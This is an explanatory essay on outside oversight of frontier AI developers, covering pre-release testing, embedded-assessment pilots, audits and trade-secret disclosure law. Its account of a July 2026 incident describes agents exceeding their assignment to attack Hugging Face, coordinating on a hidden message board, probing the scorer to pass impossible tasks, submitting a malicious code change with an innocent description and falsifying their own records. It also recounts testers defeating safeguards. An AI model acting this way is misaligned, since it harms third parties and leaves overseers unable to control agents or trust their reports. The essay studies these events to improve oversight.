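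An agency can respond to a safety recommendation by refusing to carry it out. The NTSB had long urged the FAA to require equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. In its finding on the probable cause, the NTSB listed the FAA's failure to carry out earlier recommendations, including the one on this equipment.

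The audit oversight board can offer a stronger incentive. When its report criticises an accounting firm's internal quality controls, the board keeps that part secret for a year and publishes it only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem to the board's satisfaction by then.

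## What have joint reviews of AI developers achieved so far?

Outside reviewers examine AI developers by invitation, and a company that dislikes their report doesn't have to invite them back. They can't subpoena records as the NTSB can. Even so, their access has grown from testing early versions of models in 2023 to reading the internal records of a serious incident in 2026.

### Testing before release

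Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test its models before release. OpenAI says the groups testing GPT-5 examined how well it could work alone for long periods, deceive people, evade oversight, plan laboratory experiments and attack computer systems.

Government testers have also found security flaws. In July 2025 CAISI, the US testing centre, worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI discovered. CAISI's experts first thought attackers couldn't use them. After more analysis, they combined the flaws with another kind of attack, and the combination succeeded about half the time. Testers with less time might have reported the flaws as harmless. CAISI had early access to the product but found these flaws in the released version, which the public was already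 using.

In 2026, testers at Britain's AISI got round GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, and OpenAI then changed the safeguards. But the version OpenAI supplied for the follow-up test had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

Tests of a finished model also miss what happens earlier in development. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the trouble began much earlier. Risk also depends on how a company monitors its models and responds to bad behaviour, which a tester can't learn by prompting a model.

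METR's *Frontier Risk Report* tried to deal with this by assessing whole companies instead of single models, in an exercise that METR could repeat regularly. But METR first gave each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public facts METR could publish.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The company meant to keep the agents apart, but many found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds joined an attack on Hugging Face. The Decoder reported that later that month METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside review of this incident.

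The reviewers were two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is unusually open about its weaknesses. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis.

OpenAI had planned for two days on site. The reviewers pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. On the first two visits, the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit, the reviewers got a much larger set, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. They also had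 a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the main model involved, a research model that OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too.

The reviewers checked how complete their data was by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. Someone who reads only a company's own account of an incident can't run this kind of check.

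#### What the reviewers found

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had started with an impossible task, since the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into in the intended way. These agents looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. The board let them divide up the work, and some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment but still joined in.

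The review also changed the explanation for the attack. OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. This motive is more worrying because an agent that understands how people check its work can cheat on many tasks, while a stolen answer helps with only one.

Some agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. The reviewers found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, though every case they found was a small trial. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

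#### AI agents read most of the records

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a model processes), so the three reviewers could not have read them in six days. They used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading and tried to spot-check the results. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

They also made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the reviewers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. One summary didn't make clear that an agent in the incident had acted deceptively when it submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description. Greenblatt later wrote that the output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother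 Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Another problem was that the reviewers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the conduct under review. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on it. The reviewers noticed no case in which it lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have.

The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the explanation of why the agents acted as they did. The reviewers could check a count against a sample, as they did with the 100 messages, but checking a motive requires reading a long transcript in context, and they often had to rely on an AI's summary of it.

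#### What they could not establish

The agreement with OpenAI listed seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added one about whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation.

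A regulator would probably care most about these questions. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to cooperate with each other in certain cases, which might explain a good deal, but the reviewers could not investigate this further.

The review also covered a short period. OpenAI set it as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material came from 7 July or later. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and that they compromised more of its own systems after 13 July, but both fell outside the review. Even within the period, the reviewers could not rule out that some agents had hidden their tampering.

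OpenAI published its own report on the same day as the review. According to Fortune (2026), the review was 91 pages long and OpenAI's report was 37. The review does not confirm OpenAI's report, because the reviewers had not seen it before publication and checking it was not part of their job.

#### Who controlled the text

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the review except a general description of its scope and terms. The private version had more than a hundred direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the reviewers paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some background on how it had trained and used the main model. The reviewers stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they had marked.

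In a footnote, they admit knowing that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting and editing it. They stand by their conclusions. Air accident investigators don't have this concern, because they don't need an airline's permission to investigate.

### What the companies promised in September

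Anthropic was the first to pledge to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same in response, according to the newsletter thezvi. Such access would go well beyond the July review, because an employee who wonders whether a monitor works can usually read its code, look up past alerts and ask the colleague who built it, without first agreeing on a list of questions.

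Nine days later, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which recommended that assessors in such a programme cover at least three subjects: how well a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended. GovAI also recommended that the assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising serious concerns.

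On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI describes its part as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls. This promise is easier to keep than Altman's, because a company can commission an assessment without giving anyone the access an employee has.

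### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord. According to the newsletter thezvi, the programme may well satisfy the accord, but the announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge.

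The table compares the terms. A *checkpoint* is a version of a model saved partway through training, and *reinforcement learning* is training that rewards a model for good results.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, is still under negotiation | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | The inner workings of models during training, to find and fix faults |
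| Length | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Unclear |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, code, records of flagged behaviour | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Payment | Unclear | METR's usual policy is to accept only free use of models | None; OpenAI provides computing and equipment | Unclear |
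| Staff approval | OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview; Apollo can suggest names | Unclear | OpenAI must approve each embedded assessor | Unclear |
| Redaction | OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | OpenAI can remove confidential information | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
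| Publication | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | One report, limited to released models | Findings as the work proceeds, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but this assessment covers only one training run. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

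Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than an independent review, since OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve their models. It could still make the models safer, but the other three will probably be more useful to readers who want to know whether OpenAI's safeguards work.

#### Transluce's terms

Transluce has published its conditions in more detail than the others. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff start work at OpenAI in early December. They will see the raw reasoning of several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can run some of their own tests. They will also read parts of OpenAI's *safety case*, its documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Transluce says this access isn't comparable to an employee's.

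OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, although a company could also use them to keep out a critic. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason to grant these requests.

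OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request redactions. Transluce keeps editorial control and can state publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. If they disagree, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The committee will also get the unredacted findings.

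The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. About 95% of the agents in the July attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. If Transluce's assessors found similar behaviour in such a model, they could tell the board committee but not the public. The July reviewers, by contrast, could publish their findings about the research model.

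The committee could still act on a private warning. Its chair has testified that it once asked for two releases to be delayed. But the public would have to trust the committee to act, much as people who live near a nuclear plant have to trust INPO.

#### Apollo's rule on conversations

Apollo Research's team for its review of OpenAI has six people. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the review's conditions and limits in public as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo's two reports will also list the questions it could not assess. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI can withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

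Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo verifies it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was down for a week. If Apollo can see the gap in the monitor's logs, it can report it. If it has no access to the logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

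This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, and staff do get things wrong. It also makes the most sensitive facts, which only insiders know, the easiest for the company to keep out of the report.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks for its study of the company's progress, nearly twice the length of Transluce's pilot.

Anthropic also has an arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm that is one of its commercial partners. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership that included training about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. Accenture has far more people than any of OpenAI's four assessors, and large consulting firms know how to examine a big company's controls. But Accenture also earns money by helping clients adopt Claude, so a damaging finding about Anthropic could hurt Accenture's sales.

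Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict at Enron. The limits Congress later set on auditors cover financial accounts, so they wouldn't stop a developer from choosing a business partner to assess its safety. A non-profit that refuses payment avoids this conflict, though METR's footnote shows it can still worry about losing access.

### The critics and OpenAI's answer

Much of the criticism concerns who the assessors can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". An assessor who can interview only people on a pre-approved list learns mostly about subjects that whoever wrote the list had already thought of. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably deter employees with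 complaints about the company.

None of the assessors can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. This restriction is easier to defend, because the messages also contain personal matters and plans that have nothing to do with safety. But a reviewer who can't read any of them will struggle to learn whether staff raised concerns about a model and how managers responded. OpenAI could let assessors search the channels where its safety teams discuss incidents.

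Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine and gives each of them different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms confirm this. The newsletter thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. GovAI's list also shows that no pilot is devoted to what internal agents have permission to do, although the July attack began with agents doing things OpenAI hadn't allowed.

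OpenAI replies that assessors can ask for other interviews and that the field has no standard yet for embedded assessments. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said assessors would get access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance in checking key safety claims. These are fair points about a first attempt that no law required OpenAI to make, but they don't show that the pilots meet Altman's promise.

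#### Three dismissed researchers

The argument became more heated because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the Hugging Face review. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside reviewers.

According to thezvi, the stated reason was that the three had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. A company that lets outsiders see its models needs rules on what staff may share, and it could have good reason to enforce them.

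The researchers say they fear that OpenAI is backing away from its commitment. Mikita Balesni recalled that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised far more, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly.

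Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the three employees shared and what they were allowed to share. The employees have a reason to criticise their former employer, and OpenAI has a reason to present the matter as a breach of confidentiality. Either way, staff who deal with the new assessors now know that three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with people outside the company, and some will say less than the rules allow. OpenAI could reduce this effect by giving staff a written list of what they may discuss and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it.

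### Towards formal audits

The pilots are evaluations, in which experts look for problems and report what they find. An audit, by contrast, usually checks an organisation against a standard set in advance, which makes it easier to compare companies and harder for a company to narrow the questions.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. They describe four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

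OpenAI's pilots are a long way from the highest level. An assessor who sees selected records and interviews selected staff can catch honest mistakes, but has to assume that the company isn't hiding anything elsewhere. Transluce's duty to publish refused requests helps only when Transluce knows enough to make the request.

Evaluators have also begun to agree on basic conditions for their own work. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. If every assessor did so, readers could easily compare how much time each one had and whether it could publish without approval. The standard can't make a developer offer better terms, but if all assessors insist on the same minimum, a developer will find it harder to avoid those conditions by choosing a less demanding assessor.

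California's AB 1405 provides for a public register of AI auditors, while SB 813 deals with independent organisations that would verify the safety of AI systems. The original 2025 version of SB 813 would have let developers use a model's certification as a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and Congress has its own bill, the FRONTIER Act.

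A register would identify the auditors publicly and let the state remove any that behaved badly, but it wouldn't resolve the conflict of interest that arises when a company chooses and pays its auditor. Verification bodies could have the same weakness if developers can shop around for the most lenient one, and a legal defence would give developers more reason to buy a certificate. A state could borrow from the Gujarat experiment by assigning AI auditors at random and paying them from a levy on large developers.

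Annual audits would also be better for checking whether a company keeps its logs, tests its monitors and answers its alerts than for catching fast-moving incidents. The July agents discovered the message board, organised themselves and attacked another company within about four days, so an annual auditor would at best have found the weaknesses they used. GovAI's proposal for continuous work and quarterly reports deals with this better, but it needs many more assessors. A single organisation, METR, has worked on the July incident, the monitoring tests at Anthropic and OpenAI, the four-company risk report and the study of Anthropic's progress.

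The value of an audit also depends on the standard auditors use. If they checked only whether developers had followed their own safety frameworks, the developer with the vaguest framework would find it easiest to pass.

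## When does commercial secrecy justify withholding?

Disclosure can cost a frontier developer money in two ways. Rivals can copy what the developer reveals, or customers and investors can learn something that puts them off. Trade-secret law exists to prevent the copying. But a company that decides for itself what to withhold can also call bad news a trade secret, and outsiders can't check that claim without seeing the information.

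### What the law protects

In American law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it, and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The Californian and federal definitions are similar, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains. Unlike a patent, a trade secret has no time limit, but its protection ends once the information becomes public. A rival who works out the same thing independently is free to use it.

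The economic case for secrecy is that copying can make research unprofitable. Suppose a new training method costs $100 million to develop and would bring in $150 million if only one company had it. If rivals could read about it in a system card and copy it within weeks, it might bring in only $40 million. A company that expected this wouldn't do the research, so nobody would have the method.

Now suppose the company has to publish that its safeguards fail against 5% of attacks. It might lose just as much money because customers leave, but its rivals would learn little they could use in their own products. The loss would come from customers acting on the information, which is what disclosure is meant to allow. A rough test is whether the company would still object if only its rivals saw the information and they never repeated it. It would still object to revealing the training method, but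 probably not the failure rate.

### When is publication a taking?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data on its pesticides so that it could sell them. The Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states, explains how the outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

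- Before 1972 the law did not mention disclosure. Monsanto had no promise of secrecy, so publication was not a taking.
- From 1972 to 1978 the law barred the EPA from publishing anything a company had marked as a trade secret. Publishing data from this period could be a taking.
- After 1978 the law let the EPA publish all health, safety and environmental data, including trade secrets. Monsanto knew this when it applied, so publication was not a taking.

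In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts requirement that tobacco companies give the state a list of each cigarette brand's ingredients in order of quantity. The state could publish the lists if that might reduce health risks. The judges in the majority agreed that the requirement was a taking, but not on why. The lead opinion doubted that letting a company sell a legal product was enough of a benefit to justify making it give up its recipes.

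The Ninth Circuit reached a different conclusion in *Stolfi*, a case about an Oregon law on drug prices. The law requires manufacturers to report costs, profits and other details for certain expensive drugs whose prices have risen by 10% or more in a year. The state publishes the reports but leaves out trade secrets, unless the public interest requires their release. The court compared the drug makers to Monsanto after 1978, because they know the terms and can choose not to sell in Oregon.

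The drug makers' trade association, PhRMA (2026), has asked the Supreme Court to review the case, arguing that under the ruling a drug maker can never bring a takings claim over its secrets. This overstates the ruling, because the lower court decided only that publication would not always be a taking and said the answer could depend on the secret and the reason for releasing it. The court's reasoning would still make such claims difficult to win.

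An AI developer might have a stronger claim than a drug maker, because the court relied partly on the long history of drug regulation. Nobody training a model in 2022 had much reason to expect disclosure laws. But a law that states in advance what will become public weakens this argument for later work.

### When does a report become compelled speech?

The First Amendment protects companies from some demands to speak. American courts apply one of three tests, and the choice often decides the case.

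The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" to mention that clients who lost might still owe costs. Under that test, a state can require a company to give purely factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells, if the rule is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Under *intermediate scrutiny*, the state must show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Under *strict scrutiny*, the state needs a compelling interest and a rule closely tailored to it, and few laws pass.

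In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required large social media platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court blocked those requirements because they would make a company express a view on contested political subjects.

The court upheld Oregon's drug law because it treated facts about a product's price and costs as commercial speech, and the law passed intermediate scrutiny. According to *What you don't know can hurt you*, on the legal blog partoftheappeal, mandatory reports to a government agency now face strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit only if they require a political or ideological statement. The judges also approved of having the state publish the information, which leaves companies free to say what they like to their customers. A law that requires developers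 to send AI safety figures to an agency for publication is therefore easier to defend in court than one that makes developers publish the figures themselves.

Requirements to disclose risk assessments are more vulnerable to legal challenge than requirements to disclose figures. In autumn 2026 the Ninth Circuit was still blocking a Californian law that makes companies report their financial risks from climate change, according to the law firm Akin's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261?* It was also still blocking another law's requirement to report emissions by suppliers and customers, though companies' first reports under the rest of that law were due in November. A count of AI incidents resembles a price or an emissions figure. The assessments of catastrophic risk that California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise are closer to climate-risk reports, because both require the company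 to make predictions.

### xAI's challenge in California

The main court case on AI disclosure concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022.

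Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued to block AB 2013, California's law on disclosing generative AI training data, three days before it took effect. The next day, the company posted a short summary that it said revealed no trade secrets. The company called the law "a trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would give competitors a roadmap, in a request for an injunction quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

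In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's challenge to it continued. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI hadn't claimed that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. It had also acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". A company can prove that it has a trade secret without publishing it, by giving the court the details under seal.

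xAI came closer on free speech. The judge thought the summaries were probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but an injunction requires it to be likely.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026, and the judges appeared sceptical of the company's case, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest also pressed California's lawyer on where the power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Meanwhile, developers must still post their summaries, and the lower court has paused its proceedings.

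This appeal is only about temporary relief, but the ruling could affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A ruling based on trade secrets or on AB 2013's vague wording would probably threaten those laws less. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief in the case. Its page on the brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that courts should apply only a relaxed test to factual disclosures about a product.

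#### What would rivals learn?

*What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares AB 2013's summary to the list of ingredients on food. Rashkovich's organisation filed a brief against xAI. The comparison works in one respect, since a list of ingredients doesn't include the recipe. But OpenAI's summary, as Popular AI describes it, names only broad sources such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data. This is of very little use to rivals, or to an illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on her drawings. xAI argues that rivals could learn which data to collect from even a partial account, which seems more plausible for a named specialist dataset than for "public internet data".

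Developers can sometimes disclose more useful information without giving up more secrets. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes *membership access*, in which someone submits a document and learns whether it is in the training data. The illustrator would get her answer without seeing the rest of the dataset. A rival could try to map the dataset with millions of queries, so a developer would have to limit how many it allows. The paper also notes that outsiders can't easily verify a summary of the training data by querying the finished model, since the model may have learned from a document without being able to reproduce it.

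### Do reporting duties hurt small companies?

Large companies can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue. If a report costs $1 million to prepare, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 20% for one earning $5 million. Matt Perault makes this argument for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *AI Model Facts*, he writes that a start-up may have no lawyers on staff, and that different rules in fifty states would make compliance harder still. He thinks this would leave more of the market to the largest companies.

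Perault also thinks many proposed mandates are unconstitutional, because requiring a developer to forecast harm makes it express an opinion. He cites *X Corp.* and *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement for online businesses to assess risks to children. The court did so even though the reports went to the government, so confidential reporting doesn't remove the constitutional problem. But neither case prevents a state from asking for a count of events that have already happened.

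Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in the outcome because it invests in AI start-ups and in xAI, a large company. Perault's alternative is a short fact sheet with items such as a model's release date, its languages and its scores on standard tests. These items would mostly help someone choose a chatbot and would not show how often safeguards fail.

The usual reply is to exempt small companies, as SB 53's revenue threshold does for most of its duties. Few small companies could afford to train a model large enough for that law to cover. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) suggested possible cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. Anthropic has an interest too, since its proposal would make competitors publish documents that Anthropic already publishes voluntarily.

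This reply works for SB 53 but not for AB 2013, the training-data law, which has no exemption based on size. Perault's complaint about start-ups is therefore strongest against AB 2013.

### Who has to justify a secret?

Two American systems for reporting chemicals show how much depends on what a company must do to claim secrecy.

Factories that report to the Toxics Release Inventory can keep a chemical's name secret, but they have to justify each claim to the EPA. They must show, for instance, that publication would probably cause substantial competitive harm and that rivals couldn't identify the chemical by analysing the product. The EPA still receives the real name, and the public sees a general chemical class and the number of pounds released. Anyone can ask the EPA to review a claim, and a company that makes a frivolous one can face a penalty. Factories file tens of thousands of forms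 a year, one per chemical, and claim secrecy in well under 1% of them.

FracFocus is an online register, opened in 2011, of the chemicals that companies pump underground to release oil and gas. Two organisations of state officials run it, and many states accept its forms as the disclosure their laws require. A company could replace a chemical's name with a word such as "proprietary", and FracFocus did not check whether the claim of secrecy was valid.

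The EPA analysed more than 39,000 FracFocus forms from 2011 to early 2013. Companies had withheld 11% of the ingredient entries, including at least one on more than 70% of the forms. *Hydraulic Fracturing Chemicals Reporting* (Konschnik and Dayalu, 2016) found that the share of withheld entries had risen to 16.5% in about 96,000 forms filed up to April 2015.

Some of this difference arises because rivals might want to copy a fracking fluid, while the toxic inventory mostly covers waste. But Konschnik and Dayalu found that the rate was about a quarter as high on forms that listed all of a well's chemicals together, without showing which product each came from. Rivals learn less about any one recipe from such a list, while people living near the well can still see what went into the ground.

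Oregon's drug reports had a problem similar to FracFocus's. By May 2020 manufacturers had made 4,865 secrecy claims in 1,112 reports, and PhRMA puts the total at more than 10,500 by December 2023. As of the *Stolfi* ruling, the state had never published anything that a company had claimed as a trade secret. The state's lawyer told the court that the lawsuit may have discouraged it from doing so.

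### Redaction under SB 53 and the EU's AI Act

SB 53 falls between the two chemical systems. A developer can redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

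This is stricter than FracFocus because the developer must give a reason. But the developer doesn't have to send the unredacted version to anyone when it publishes, so there is no routine check like the EPA's. The state could look at the original in an investigation, and the five-year rule helps ensure it still exists. California could strengthen the system cheaply by having an official examine a random sample of redactions each year.

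The EU relies more on confidential disclosure. A developer can't withhold information the European Commission is entitled to just because it is a trade secret. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and others who enforce the law to keep trade secrets and source code confidential, ask only for data they strictly need, protect it against hackers and delete it when they no longer need it. The public can't read this material, so it has to trust the Commission to notice any problems.

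Neither system gives outsiders an easy way to challenge a redaction. SB 53 has no equivalent of the petition to the EPA. AI developers could also easily satisfy a test based on whether a company usually keeps the information private, like the one in the American grocers' case, because they keep almost everything private.

### Which AI information is worth protecting?

The pesticide law of 1978 drew a useful line between safety data, which it opened up, and manufacturing and quality-control processes, which it generally kept secret. For AI, this would mean publishing what tests and monitors found while protecting the details of how a company builds its models. Six items might be handled as follows, where a *bound reviewer* is someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

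| Item | Value to rivals | Value for safety | Suitable release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | High | High for a few questions, such as whether the company trained a model against its own monitor | Details to a bound reviewer; answers to those questions in public |
| Computing power used | High before a model's release, lower later | Medium; a jump can signal new capabilities | To the regulator at once; a rounded public figure after a delay |
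| Incident counts | Low | High | Public totals by type and severity |
| Evaluation scores | Low for released models, higher for secret ones | High | Public on release; earlier to the regulator |
| Safeguard failure rates | Low for the rate, higher for the safeguard's design | High | Public rate; test records to a bound reviewer |
| Monitoring coverage | Low | High | Public percentage; list of internal systems to the regulator |

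#### Totals

A developer can hide the details of each event by publishing only totals, but the totals can still reveal commercial information. For example, if it reports 60 unauthorised actions in 5 million monitored runs, rivals learn roughly how heavily it uses its agents. Publishing only the rate, 12 per million, avoids this. The regulator would still need both original numbers, because a rate based on three incidents is much less reliable than one based on 300.

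Industry totals protect companies less than they might expect when only a few companies contribute. If two developers report a combined figure for computing power, each can subtract its own share to find the other's. With five developers this no longer works, unless some of them share their figures or one accounts for nearly the whole total.

Charnock and colleagues suggest another way to hide the scale of a developer's computing. The developer would report what share of the computing it uses to run models internally goes to models doing sensitive work such as AI research, averaged over a month. A rise from 20% to 60% would be an important warning even if nobody outside knew how many chips were involved. Rivals would see it too, and Charnock and colleagues worry that this could push them to speed up their own research, so they suggest that in such cases the developer give the figure only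 to regulators or to outside experts under a confidentiality agreement.

#### Delay

Delayed publication suits information that rivals can use only for a while. News of a large training run could help a rival plan its own release, but it is much less useful once the finished model is on sale. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies immediately tell auditors and regulators how an internal model relates to their public ones, and publish this after a short delay. If a company never releases the model, the delay needs a fixed end, such as twelve months after staff begin using the model, or the company could keep the information secret forever.

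Commercial secrecy doesn't justify delaying the publication of incident counts. Customers and regulators need to know about a rise in failures while it is happening, and a rival can't build a better model from a quarterly count.

#### Bound reviewers

Reviewers can't answer some safety questions without looking at protected methods. A reviewer might need to read the training code to check whether a company rewarded its model for avoiding alerts. The company can reasonably keep the code from the public, but the reviewer should be able to publish the answer. The redaction terms in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI follow this principle.

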